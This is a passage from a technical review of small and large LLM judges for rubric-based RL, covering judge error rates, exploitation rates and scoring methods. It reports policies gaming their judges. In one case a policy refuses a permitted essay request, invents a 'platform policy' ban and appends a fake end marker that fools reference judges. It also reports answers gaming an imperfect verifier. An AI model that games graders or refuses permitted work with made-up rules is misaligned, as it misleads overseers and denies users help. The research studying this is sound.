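The judge uses the least compute when it gives only its verdict. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, to output 1 for yes or 0 for no, without an explanation. They compared it with GPT-4o on 4,518 verdicts about science answers. The small judge gave a wrong yes in 33.7% of cases and a wrong no in 4.2%. It was also a much weaker model than GPT-4o, so these errors can't all be attributed to the missing explanation.

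### How often judges are wrong

Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues had several candidate judges grade the untrained policy's answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. They then compared each judge's grades with the majority vote of their reference panel.

| Judge | Domain | Agrees with panel | Wrong yes | Wrong no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
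| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Medicine | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Science | 67.5% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Mahmoud and colleagues call the last two columns false-positive and false-negative rates, but the figures are shares of all verdicts, since each row adds up to 100% apart from rounding. The usual false-positive rate is a share of only the items that a response fails, so it would be higher.

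On another set of medical prompts, strong judges credited the untrained policy with about 29% of the checklist weight. If its answers meet 30% of the items here, a rough calculation suggests that GPT-4o-mini passes about 15% of the items the answers fail, and that about 31% of its yes verdicts are wrong. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures are about 7% and 15%. Qwen3-30B-A3B passes more than half of the failed items, and it makes few wrong-no errors mainly because it gives so many yes verdicts.

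The panel makes mistakes too. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the judges with about 3,200 expert verdicts in each domain, using macro-F1, a measure that gives equal importance to met and unmet items. The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and GPT-OSS-120B scored just over 80 in both domains. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. GPT-OSS-120B was about as accurate as the panel's members by this measure, so some of its disagreements with the panel may be the panel's errors.

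Rao and Callison-Burch tested how reliable judges are on items of different weights, using 931 expert-written items for research reports. The weights run from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (core finding). Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judged reports from three AI research systems and agreed with each other on 74% of verdicts for items of weight 1 and on about 81% for items of weights 2 and 3.

Agreement on the core items was much lower for better reports. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.64 for the weakest system's reports and 0.31 for the strongest system's. If the same happens in training, judges will become less consistent as the policy improves.

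Gemini 3 Flash gave the yes verdict in 452 of the 600 cases where the two judges disagreed. No human determined which judge was right, so the result shows only that Gemini was more lenient. Developers still have a reason to choose it, because it cost about 0.7 cents per verdict on these long reports, while Claude cost about 4 cents.

Rao and Callison-Burch also built a set of 100 artificial chatbot conversations in which 28 replies contained factual errors. Gemini 3 Flash recognized 70 of the 72 accurate replies but marked 11 of the 28 inaccurate ones as accurate. It judged the length of 11 of 14 overlong replies to be "just right". A language model wrote both the conversations and the reference labels, so the exact numbers may be off. If a judge misses factual errors and excess length, absence items would have little effect, even in a checklist with plenty of them.

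### Why a wrong yes does more damage in training

When the judge only grades a fixed set of answers, a wrong yes and a wrong no on items of equal weight distort the scores by the same amount. In training, the policy changes its answers in response to the verdicts, so the two errors have different effects.

Suppose the judge in the fever example accepts "keep a close eye on your baby" as a description of warning signs. The sentence earns 2 of the 11 points, as much as a list of the actual signs would. Rollouts that contain it tend to score above their group's average, so the policy writes it more often and the judge makes the same mistake more often. Training also doesn't push the policy to learn the real signs, because the vague sentence already earns full credit for the item.

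Suppose the judge wrongly rejects a good list of warning signs. The policy becomes less likely to write the list that way, so this error becomes rarer. If the judge accepts another wording of the same signs, the policy can switch to it and the parent loses little. The harm lasts when the judge rejects every wording, because the policy then earns no reward for including the information.

Training therefore tends to make wrong yeses more common and wrong noes rarer, so the overall agreement rate is a poor guide for choosing a judge. If an item describes a fault and carries a negative weight, wrong noes tend to become more common instead, because the policy benefits when the judge misses the fault.

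### The exploitation rate

Mahmoud and colleagues measured this process by looking at the items for which the policy had just started to get credit. Every 25 training steps, they had it answer the same 300 test prompts. Let $N_{j,t}$ be 1 if the training judge credits item $j$ at checkpoint $t$ but did not credit it at the previous one. Let $J_{j,t}$ be 1 if all three members of the panel reject the item at checkpoint $t$. The exploitation rate is

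$$E_t = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, N_{j,t}\, J_{j,t}}{\sum_j w_j\, N_{j,t}}$$

where the sums run over all items for all the test prompts. A rate of 40% means that the panel unanimously rejects 40% of the newly credited weight.

With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

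The level of the rate is hard to interpret because random judging errors raise it even if the policy learns nothing. If the policy never satisfies an item and the judge credits it by mistake one time in ten, the item will count as newly credited at about 9% of checkpoints, wrongly each time. An item that the policy always satisfies and the judge always credits never counts as newly credited. The steady rates under GPT-OSS-120B could therefore come mostly from random judging errors. Mahmoud and colleagues read them as hacking that a stronger judge reduces but doesn't eliminate, which is a somewhat stronger claim than this measure can support.

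Noise could also explain part of the increase under GPT-4o-mini, because once the policy runs out of real improvements, a larger share of the newly credited items will be mistakes. The stronger evidence of hacking is that the training reward kept climbing while the panel's reward in medicine rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. Answers also grew to 4.1 times their original length, compared with 2.8 times under GPT-OSS-120B.

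Mahmoud and colleagues describe the exploitation rates as lower bounds, because a credit counts as wrong only if all three panel members reject it. This rule is cautious, but it doesn't protect against all three making the same mistake.

Results were similar on HealthBench, with a different judge and physician-written items. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. (The paper puts the loss at 25% of the earlier gain, but its checkpoint scores give about 19%.) The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 at step 350 and 0.316 at step 450. So training with even the weak judge improved the policy, and although the later training did harm, most of the gain remained.

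A larger policy doesn't seem to avoid the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run under GPT-4o-mini with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion. The larger policies earned more reward from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

### Three kinds of wrongly credited item

The four main runs produced 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited an item that the whole panel rejected. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the judges' explanations and described in one sentence what the training judge had failed to check. A smaller model then sorted the descriptions into three kinds.

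In 36.0% of cases, the response met only part of a compound item. For example, an item might ask for the dose of a drug and the reason for lowering it in kidney disease, and the judge marks it yes when the response gives only the dose. Nearly all of these cases involved a missing second requirement. The rest involved lists that were too short, such as two symptoms where the item asked for three.

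In another 34.6%, the judge credited the response with saying something it hadn't said. For example, if a response recommends eating less salt, the judge might decide that it also states that salt raises blood pressure. Xie and colleagues report a similar error on a question about the main process that releases energy in stars. The answer is "Conversion of hydrogen into helium via nuclear fusion." One item requires the answer to explain that fusion turns mass into energy. The small judge marked this item as met, even though the answer never mentions it.

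The remaining 29.4% were loose matches. In most of them, the response was on the right topic but didn't make the specific claim the item required. For example, a judge might credit a response for saying that blood volume changes in pregnancy when the item requires the claim that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass. In the other loose matches, the judge accepted a related concept as equivalent.

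The judge made these errors on compound items even though its instructions were to say no if any part was missing. Splitting these items might help more than better instructions, since a missing part would then be an ordinary unmet item. But even if this worked every time, it would prevent only about a third of the wrongly given credits, and checklist writers already have reason not to split items too finely.

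GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three kinds were nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect basic limits of checklist judging more than the weaknesses of a particular model. That's plausible, though one model described every case and another sorted them, which could make the judges' errors look more alike than they are.

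The stable proportions also suggest that these policies wrote more and more of the vague or incomplete material that the judges had accepted from the start, rather than finding a new way to exploit them.

### Better judges, better policies?

Developers usually choose a judge by testing it on a fixed set of answers. The results of Mahmoud and colleagues partly support this, because the more accurate of their two judges also produced the better policies. But other experiments show that the most accurate judge doesn't always give the best training reward.

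Xie and colleagues wanted a judge that needed little enough compute to run on every rollout. They trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict GPT-4o's verdict from Qwen3-1.7B's internal activations after it had read the prompt, response and item. On held-out science answers, the probe reached a macro-F1 of 0.835, compared with 0.443 for the same model's written verdicts and 0.449 for a score based on its probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Wrong yeses fell from 33.7% of all verdicts to 6.7%, while wrong noes rose from 4.2% to 9.0%. The small model's activations apparently contain much more information about whether a response meets an item than its written verdicts do.

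For GRPO training, Xie and colleagues fitted a probe to 500 labelled responses, at a cost of about $2.43. Training with the probe raised the policy's checklist score, as judged by GPT-4o on 100 test prompts, from 0.232 to 0.643. Training with written verdicts from the larger Qwen3-8B gave a score of 0.594 and took 10.7 times as much judging time. Total training time differed much less (about 11 hours against 9) because many judging calls ran in parallel.

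The probe clearly saves judging time, but the evidence that it produces a better policy is weaker. The confidence intervals for the two scores overlap heavily, and Xie and colleagues trained each configuration only once. The probe was also trained to imitate GPT-4o, which graded the final answers, and this gave it an advantage over the 8B judge. The probe-trained policy improved from 33.5% to 38.8% on GPQA-Diamond, which is scored against an answer key, but Xie and colleagues did not report this test for the policy trained with the 8B judge.

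A probe built from Qwen3-8B was the most accurate judge on fixed science answers, with a macro-F1 of 0.864, but the policy trained with it scored only 0.506, the lowest of all the trained policies. In a sample of eight rollout groups from late in training, this probe gave every answer a reward above 0.95, and the rewards within each group were almost identical. Since GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, it was probably turning tiny, meaningless differences into full-sized advantages. The 1.7B probe also gave high rewards, averaging 0.91, but they varied more, which gave GRPO more to learn from.

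A score can fall during training without hacking, as a small run by Rao and Callison-Burch shows. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy for 50 steps on instruction-following prompts with an average of 7.4 expert-written checklist items each, using Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. The validation score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 at step 25, then fell to 0.629 by step 45. The same judge scored both training and validation, and the score on the training prompts also fell, so the policy wasn't gaining reward by giving worse answers. Unstable training seems a more likely cause.

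The improvement at step 25 is uncertain too. Rao and Callison-Burch picked that checkpoint because it had the highest validation score, and selecting a checkpoint this way tends to exaggerate the gain. When GPT-5.4-mini judged newly sampled answers, the gain was 0.023 instead of 0.039, too small to distinguish from chance with 81 prompts.

### When the reference judge is fooled as well

Liu and colleagues tested whether judges that reason before scoring are harder to exploit. They treated GPT-OSS-120B as the reference judge and used its ratings to train smaller Qwen3 judges, some with reasoning and some without. These judges then supplied the reward for GRPO training on general user requests.

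Most policies trained with the non-reasoning judges eventually received the maximum rating of 9 from the training judge, while the reference judge's ratings fell. Judges with up to 14 billion parameters delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. Giving the 14B judge a checklist for each prompt, written by the reference judge, raised its agreement with the reference judge from 87.8 to 89.7 but didn't prevent the decline either. This judge still gave one overall rating, so the experiment is weak evidence about judges that give a verdict on each item.

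With the reasoning judges, the reference judge's ratings rose along with the training reward, so these runs looked like a success by the two-reward comparison. Agreement on fixed answers would not have predicted this result, since a 4B reasoning judge agreed with the reference slightly less often than the 14B non-reasoning judge did. The benefit depended on first training the judge to imitate the reference judge's reasoning. When Liu and colleagues skipped that stage, the reference judge's ratings of the policies again fell.

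Liu and colleagues then read the answers of a Llama-3.1-8B policy they had trained with the 4B reasoning judge. When asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, the policy refused, claiming that "platform policy" prohibited writing essays. It then added a fake end-of-answer marker, a note praising the refusal, and an invented rule that banned exactly this request. The policy used the same strategy in all of the more than 100 answers they inspected.

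The reference judge kept rating these refusals highly even after Liu and colleagues rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick. GPT-4.1 made the same error on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, where it chose the policy's answers over a baseline model's about 90% of the time. This placed the policy, a small model, above Gemini 2.5.

This weakens the evidence from any reference judge, including the panel used by Mahmoud and colleagues. If the training and reference rewards both rise, the policy may have improved, or it may have learned to produce answers that both judges wrongly reward. A panel of models from three companies is probably harder to exploit than a single model, but the success against GPT-4.1 shows that an exploit can also work on a judge from outside the training setup. Liu and colleagues did not test whether checking individual items would help,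 but it might, because a refusal to write an essay contains almost nothing that a presence item could credit.

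## Turning a verdict into a number: yes or no, probability, or partial credit

The reward formulas take a number for each item, which so far has been 1 for yes and 0 for no, as in the training runs of Mahmoud and colleagues. This discards information, because a judge that answers "Yes" may have been almost certain or very close to answering "No". Researchers have tried to keep more of that information by reading the judge's confidence from its output probabilities, or by letting the judge give half a point.

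### Three scores for one verdict

Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could write. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, ask a judge whether a response meets an item, have it write a single token, and read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The log-odds score is

$$d = \log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No})$$

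and it is positive when the judge leans toward yes. The binary score is 1 if $d \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise. The probability score passes $d$ through the sigmoid function:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}} = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes})+P(\text{No})}$$

| Log-odds score | Binary score | Probability score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.550 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.982 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.9997 |

The binary score treats a near coin toss and a near certainty alike. Raising the log-odds from 0.2 to 4 adds 0.43 to the probability, while raising them from 4 to 8, a slightly larger step, adds only 0.018.

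A judge that answers in one token can't explain its answer, and Fan and colleagues switched off the judge's reasoning. If the judge explained first, its explanation would usually determine the verdict, so the probabilities would probably be close to 0 or 1.

The probabilities can help even if the final score is a plain yes or no. Xie and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B as a judge of science answers, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the reference. Counting log-odds above zero as a yes gave a macro-F1 of 0.756, compared with 0.609 for the verdicts Qwen3-8B wrote out. The two methods used differently worded prompts, which may explain some of the gap.

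### Ties and saturation

Binary scores allow few distinct rewards. Six equally weighted items have only seven possible totals, so at least two rollouts in any group of eight must tie. Tied rollouts get the same advantage even if one is clearly better. If all the rollouts in a group tie, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out that different sets of met items can give the same total, and they separate such responses with a statistical model, covered in a later section.

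Probability scores break most of these ties, but often by a small margin. In tests by Fan and colleagues, 57% to 94% of the probability scores were above 0.98 or below 0.02, depending on the judge and the data. When scores saturate like this, their sum is close to a count of the yes verdicts. The researchers also looked at pairs in which the better response had received fewer yes verdicts. Probability scores corrected the order in at most 15% of these pairs, and in none for one combination of judge and data.

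*Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), which combines a judge's score with a test of whether a plan works when executed, proves that a judge score adds nothing to the ranking within a GRPO group if it is the same for every rollout. It argues that a saturated score, which is nearly constant, adds almost nothing. That is reasonable when another part of the reward varies, but when the judge supplies the whole reward, GRPO enlarges the small differences that remain.

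This probably happened to the 8B probe that Xie and colleagues trained. Late in training, the standard deviation of its rewards within a group averaged 0.0005, compared with 0.102 for written yes-or-no verdicts from the same 8B model. Binary scores can therefore leave more usable variation than probabilities do, although these two judges also differed in how they reached their verdicts.

### Reward gain

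Log-odds scores don't saturate, but they give more influence to items the judge is more confident about. A judge may be very confident about whether an answer mentions hydration and much less so about whether its list of warning signs is adequate. The hydration item then moves the average log-odds much further, even if both items have the same weight.

Fan and colleagues call the size of this movement the item's reward gain. Let $D_k$ be the score on item $k$, and let $Y_k$ be 1 if the response truly meets the item and 0 if it doesn't. The gain is

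$$\Delta_k = \big(\text{average } D_k \text{ where } Y_k = 1\big) - \big(\text{average } D_k \text{ where } Y_k = 0\big)$$

where the averages run over the responses in the group. If the item's weight is $w_k$, its real influence on the expected reward is $w_k\Delta_k$.

With Mistral-7B, a small open model, as the judge, the items' gains averaged 22.0 with log-odds scores, with a standard deviation of 9.3. Switching to another score doesn't make the gains equal. With probability scores, they averaged 0.71 with a standard deviation of 0.35, a slightly larger spread relative to the average, and binary scores gave similar figures. For a binary score, the gain is the judge's rate of correct yeses minus its rate of wrong yeses, so an item that the judge always marks as met has a gain of zero.

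Unequal gains can rank the wrong answer first. For example, suppose three items from the fever checklist have equal weight, and the judge's log-odds for each item depend only on whether it is met.

| Item | Log-odds if unmet | Log-odds if met | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydration | −6 | 6 | 12 |
| Taking the temperature | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| Warning signs | −1 | 2 | 3 |

Answer T covers temperature and warning signs, while answer H covers only hydration, but T's average log-odds score is −0.67 and H's is 1.33. The judge made no mistakes. H scores higher because the judge gives its most extreme log-odds on hydration, the one item H meets.

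Fan and colleagues split the difference between any two rewards into three parts. They first write each score as

$$D_{ik} = a_k + \Delta_k Y_{ik} + \varepsilon_{ik}$$

where $a_k$ is the item's average score among responses that don't meet it, and the residual $\varepsilon_{ik}$ is how far response $i$ falls from the average for its kind. Let $S_i$ be the number of items that response $i$ meets, $K$ the number of items and $\bar\Delta$ the average gain. Then

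$$R_i - R_j = \underbrace{\frac{\bar\Delta\,(S_i - S_j)}{K}}_{\text{base signal}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\Delta_k - \bar\Delta)(Y_{ik} - Y_{jk})}_{\text{gain imbalance}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\varepsilon_{ik} - \varepsilon_{jk})}_{\text{residual}}$$

The base signal depends only on how many more items one response meets. The gain imbalance compares the gains of the items that only one of the two responses meets. In the example, the average gain is 6, so the base signal puts T ahead by 6/3 = 2. The gain imbalance is (−3 − 3 − 6)/3 = −4. The residual is zero, so T ends up 2 points behind.

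The imbalance helps when the better response meets the high-gain items. With Mistral-7B on one test set, log-odds scores ordered 99.0% of pairs correctly when the imbalance favoured the better response and 86.4% when it favoured the worse one. The formula makes a gap like this almost inevitable, but its size shows that the imbalance matters in practice.

### Why equalizing the gains makes the ranking worse

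The obvious correction is to give every item the same gain. Fan and colleagues did this using the true labels, which would not be available in a real training run. They subtracted $a_k$ from each score and divided the result by $\Delta_k$, so that unmet items average 0 and met items average 1.

They then measured how often a group's rewards put all its responses in the right order. Accuracy fell for log-odds scores with both judges on both test sets. With Qwen3.6-27B, a stronger open judge, it fell from 84.9% to 79.1% on one set and from 37.0% to 21.9% on the other. Accuracy also fell for probability scores in all four settings, by 0.9 to 5.5 points.

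Fan and colleagues attribute this to the residuals. Dividing by the gain removes the imbalance, but it also divides the residual. Suppose the hydration and warning-signs scores in the example are each off by 2. The two errors shift the reward equally before the correction, but afterward the hydration error counts as 2/12 and the warning-signs error as 2/3, four times as much. The correction therefore gives the most weight to noise on the items that the judge separates least well.

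Part of the drop may come from items that every response in a group met, or that none did. These items have no measurable gain, and Fan and colleagues left their scores unchanged. A group could then mix corrected items, where meeting the item adds about 1, with uncorrected log-odds that vary by several points for no good reason. On the set where accuracy fell by 15 points, 444 of the 565 groups had at least one uncorrected item. Probability scores already range from 0 to 1, so they largely avoid this problem, and their smaller losses are probably a fairer measure of the effect of equalizing.

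### Clipping to the group's own range

Fan and colleagues instead limit how much any single score can matter. Their method, Dual-Center Clipping, pools the log-odds scores of all the rollouts on all the items for a prompt and sorts them. It tries every way of splitting the sorted list into a low cluster and a high cluster, and keeps the split for which the scores lie closest in total to the median of their own cluster. The two medians, $c_-$ and $c_+$, become the limits. Each score $d$ is replaced with

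$$h = \min\{c_+, \max\{c_-, d\}\}$$

and the reward is the average of the clipped scores. No labels are needed, and the limits are recalculated for each new group.

For a group of only T and H, the pooled scores are −6, −1, −1, 2, 2 and 6. The best split puts three scores in each cluster, with medians −1 and 2. T's scores become −1, 2 and 2, and H's become 2, −1 and −1.

| Score | Answer T (two items met) | Answer H (one item met) |
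|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −0.67 | 1.33 |
| Clipped log-odds | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Probability | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Binary | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The binary and probability scores also rank this pair correctly, because all six verdicts are correct. Clipping helps more when the judge narrowly gets a verdict wrong, because it preserves the differences between scores that fall within the limits. In pairs where the better response had fewer yes verdicts, clipping ranked it higher 19% to 36% of the time, compared with 0% to 15% for probability scores.

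Fan and colleagues also note that clipping saturates only 51% to 52% of scores, whichever judge is used. This follows from the method, because about half of each cluster always lies at or beyond its median.

### How well each score ranks fixed responses

The ranking tests used two sets of responses. The first came from PointRubric, which Xie and colleagues built, and covered 417 prompts with six items and four responses each. One response was written to meet every item and another to be irrelevant, so some of the comparisons are easy. GPT-4o supplied the labels. Fan and colleagues made the second set, RubricHub-6, from 565 prompts with 16 items each. They had GPT-6 Astra write the responses and chose six per prompt that met different numbers of items. A model also reviewed the labels for this set, so neither set has human ground truth.

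The table gives the percentage of groups in which the rewards put all the responses in the right order.

| Score | Mistral-7B, PointRubric | Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 31.4 | 2.3 | 62.8 | 17.2 |
| Log-odds | 75.3 | 14.9 | 84.9 | 37.0 |
| Probability | 74.6 | 13.5 | 85.1 | 36.1 |
| Clipped log-odds | 77.2 | 16.1 | 85.4 | 42.1 |

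Binary scores do very badly here, partly because the measure is strict. It counts a tie between a better and a worse response as a failure, just like a reversal, and one failure means the whole group fails. In training, a tie only gives the two rollouts the same advantage, whereas a reversal pushes the policy in the wrong direction. When Fan and colleagues checked only whether the top-scoring response was truly the best, binary scores from Qwen3.6-27B reached 95.0% on PointRubric, against 96.2% for log-odds.

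Clipping came first in every column, though sometimes narrowly. With Qwen3.6-27B as the judge, it beat probability scores by one group out of 417 on PointRubric, and plain log-odds by 29 groups out of 565 on RubricHub-6.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the upper limit. Across all four settings, log-odds scores ranked 961 of the 1,964 groups correctly. Capping only the high scores raised this to 1,004, and adding the lower limit raised it to 1,007. A fixed limit works less well. Replacing every positive score with zero worked well with Qwen3.6-27B but cut accuracy on PointRubric with Mistral-7B from 75.3% to 32.4%, presumably because Mistral-7B often gives positive scores to both met and unmet items.

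Fan and colleagues also tried to reduce saturation by dividing the log-odds by a constant before applying the sigmoid. Even with a divisor of 32, probability scores did worse than clipping in all four settings, so saturation can't be the only reason for the gap.

### From ranking to training

Fan and colleagues then trained Mistral-7B with GRPO on RubricHub writing prompts with 31 or 32 items each. Qwen3.6-27B was the judge, and the runs differed only in how they scored the items. A separate critic model rated the trained policies' answers on WritingBench, a writing benchmark scored from 10 to 100. The results are averages over three training seeds.

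| Training reward | WritingBench |
|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 43.32 |
| Log-odds | 45.83 |
| Probability | 48.53 |
| Clipped log-odds | 52.24 |

The standard deviations across seeds were all below 0.5, so chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain the order. The critic was not the training judge, so the gains are less likely to come from exploiting the judge's errors. But the critic is also a language model, and the two may share preferences, such as for longer or more elaborate writing.

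None of the trained runs used binary scoring. It might have done better here than in the ranking tests, because 31 items allow many more distinct totals than six. The experiment therefore does not show whether clipping, or any use of the judge's confidence, trains a better writer than yes-or-no scores would.

Ranking accuracy also predicted training results poorly. With Qwen3.6-27B as the judge, log-odds and probability scores were within a point of each other in accuracy on both test sets, but the policy trained with probability scores ended 2.7 points higher. One possible reason is that log-odds have no upper limit, so a policy can keep raising its reward by making the judge more confident about an item it already meets. A test on a fixed set of responses can't reveal this.

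### Half a point for a partly met item

The judge can also give partial credit directly. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, trained a model that answers questions about images. When a program could check an item, a language model extracted the relevant value from the response and the program compared it with the target. A judge scored the remaining items 0, 0.5 or 1.

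Half credit suits the most common kind of wrong yes that Mahmoud and colleagues found, in which a response meets only part of a compound item. If an item asks for a drug's dose and the reason for lowering it, a response with only the dose could earn 0.5 instead of a wrong 1. Adding the reason would still raise the reward. But half credit can also reward vague answers that a strict judge would have failed, and it gives the judge one more boundary to get wrong. Yu and colleagues' judge chose the right credit for only 77.0% of these items before training and 93.1% after, measured against the combined verdicts of several stronger models.

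The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), on training a research agent, describes the opposite choice, which was to convert three-level judgments to binary ones using a rule that depended on the kind of item. The report gives noise in the middle level as the reason, and it reports that binary scores made the rewards more discriminative. Both choices are plausible, and the better one probably depends on whether the judge can reliably recognize a half-met item.

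Yu and colleagues also rescale the scores on each item within a group. They had noticed that programs often give very similar scores to responses of different quality. A transcription with one mistake and a transcription with ten can both score above 0.9 when the program measures how much of the text matches. Their method stretches the group's scores so that the differences become larger, but without turning a group of failures into successes. With a threshold of 0.5, it works as follows:

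- If all the scores are at or above the threshold and at least one is higher, it stretches them over the range from 0.5 to 1.
- If all of them are at or below it and at least one is lower, it stretches them over the range from 0 to 0.5.
- If some are above and some are below, it stretches them over the full range from 0 to 1.

Scores of 0.90, 0.94 and 0.99 thus become 0.50, 0.72 and 1. If all the scores are the same, they become 1 if they are above the threshold and 0 if below it. Judge scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 stay the same at this threshold, so the rescaling affects only items that a program scores on a finer scale.

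The stretching ignores how large the original differences were. A transcription that scores 0.97 gets 0.5 if every other rollout scores higher. Yu and colleagues set the reward for the whole response to zero if two essential items have rescaled scores of at least 0.5 but below 1. A response that is very good on two such items, but not quite the best in its group on either, can therefore get a reward of zero.

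The full method still beat ordinary training on verifiable final answers. Averaged over 15 visual question benchmarks, it scored 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 with three sets of training data, while the ordinary method scored 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4. The model scored 73.5 before this training. The two methods differed in their checklists, judging, partial credit and rescaling together, so these comparisons don't show whether partial credit or rescaling helped.

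### Expected ratings from two judges

A judge's probabilities can also refine a rating scale. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, had two judges read the whole checklist and rate each response from 1 to 5. They used the probabilities of all five ratings instead of just the rating that the judge wrote. If $p(k)$ is the probability of rating $k$, the expected rating and the judge's confidence are

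$$E = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,p(k), \qquad c = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k=1}^{5}(k-E)^2\,p(k)}$$

and the reward is the average of the two expected ratings, weighted by confidence and divided by 5.

Suppose one judge puts 60% probability on a rating of 4 and 40% on a 5. Its expected rating is 4.4 and its confidence is 0.81. The other judge is split evenly between 1 and 5, which gives an expected rating of 3 and a confidence of 0.2. The average weighted by confidence is 4.12, which is much closer to the confident judge's 4.4 than the plain average of 3.7 is.

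Liu and colleagues also dropped rollouts on which the judges strongly disagreed, by replacing each one's reward with the average of the others in its group, which makes its advantage zero. With these rollouts dropped, a 4-billion-parameter policy trained with DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini as judges scored 0.364 on HealthBench with expected ratings and 0.295 with whole-number ratings. Without dropping them, it scored 0.330 with expected ratings, slightly below the 0.339 with GPT-4o-mini as the only judge.

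There are reasons to doubt that the 6.9-point gain came only from reading the same judges' probabilities. The comparison also added the confidence weights, and it seems to have changed the scale, because Liu and colleagues describe a 1-to-10 scale for whole-number ratings. Results also seem to vary a lot between runs. When the researchers changed only the confidence formula, the score on a 1,000-prompt subset of HealthBench fell from 0.336 to 0.214, below the untrained model's 0.266. Both formulas give a weighted average of the same two ratings, so such a large drop is hard to attribute to the formula alone.

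GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, but the combined method still came first when GLM-5.3-Flash, which was not a training judge, regraded them. On GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key, the combined method scored 0.412 against 0.406 for the best single judge, a difference that was not significant across five seeds.

These judges rate whole responses, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about scoring individual items. The method also needs access to the judge's probabilities, which Gemini's interface did not provide.

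### Which score is easier to hack?

Each scoring method gives the policy different incentives. The table shows how much an item's score rises when a change in wording raises the judge's log-odds without improving the response.

| Change in the judge's log-odds | Log-odds score | Probability score | Binary score |
|---|---|---|---|
| From −0.1 to 0.1 | +0.2 | +0.05 | +1 |
| From 2 to 6 | +4 | +0.12 | 0 |
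| From 6 to 10 | +4 | +0.002 | 0 |

The case for binary scores is that they don't reward a policy for making the judge more confident in the same verdict. If a response already lists the warning signs, adding an authoritative heading or repeating the list earns nothing more. With log-odds scores, such additions might keep raising the reward indefinitely. Probability scores limit these gains, though GRPO can magnify the small ones that remain if the rollouts otherwise score the same.

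Binary scores give full credit even when the judge wrongly accepts a response by a narrow margin. If "keep a close eye on your baby" barely passes as a description of warning signs, it scores as high as an excellent list. A probability score would give it about half as much, so training would still favor the list. This advantage disappears if the judge is confidently wrong, because the probability score is then also close to 1.

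*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026), which rewards a model for fooling a judge in a Turing-style test, compared several functions of the judge's probability as the GRPO reward. The logarithm of the probability gave the best improvement. Raising the log-odds from −8 to −4 increases this reward by about 4, but raising them from 4 to 8 increases it by only 0.02. The model therefore gains a lot from fixing a clear failure but, much as with an upper clipping limit, gains little from making the judge more confident in a yes.

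The upper limit that Fan and colleagues use also reduces the reward for extra confidence, but it depends on the current group of rollouts. If the policy learns to make the judge more confident about all of them, the limit rises too. Fan and colleagues did not test whether the policy exploits this.

Binary scores don't prevent hacking. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a small experiment that used GRPO to train a model against an imperfect verifier, which accepted or rejected each answer. The acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4% while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%, and all five seeds showed the same pattern. Before this training, more than half of the accepted answers were already wrong, so the policy could raise its acceptance rate by producing more of the kinds of wrong answers that the verifier accepted.

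Binary scores can also hide differences between policies. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (2026) points out that if two policies produce the same distribution of verdicts, nobody can tell them apart without outside evidence. Continuous scores would reveal some of these differences, but the paper identifies a kind of shift that they would also miss.

Finding out which score is safer requires training runs that differ only in the score, with independent judges checking the results. Ranking accuracy on fixed responses isn't enough, because the reward doesn't change those responses. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) reports such training runs, but its judge answered a single safety question rather than a checklist.

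The judge, a commercial model called Jev, returned the probability that a response meaningfully helps someone cause harm. In one condition, the reward for responses to harmful prompts was 1 minus this probability. In the other, it was 1 if the probability was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each reward for 300 steps, using two seeds.

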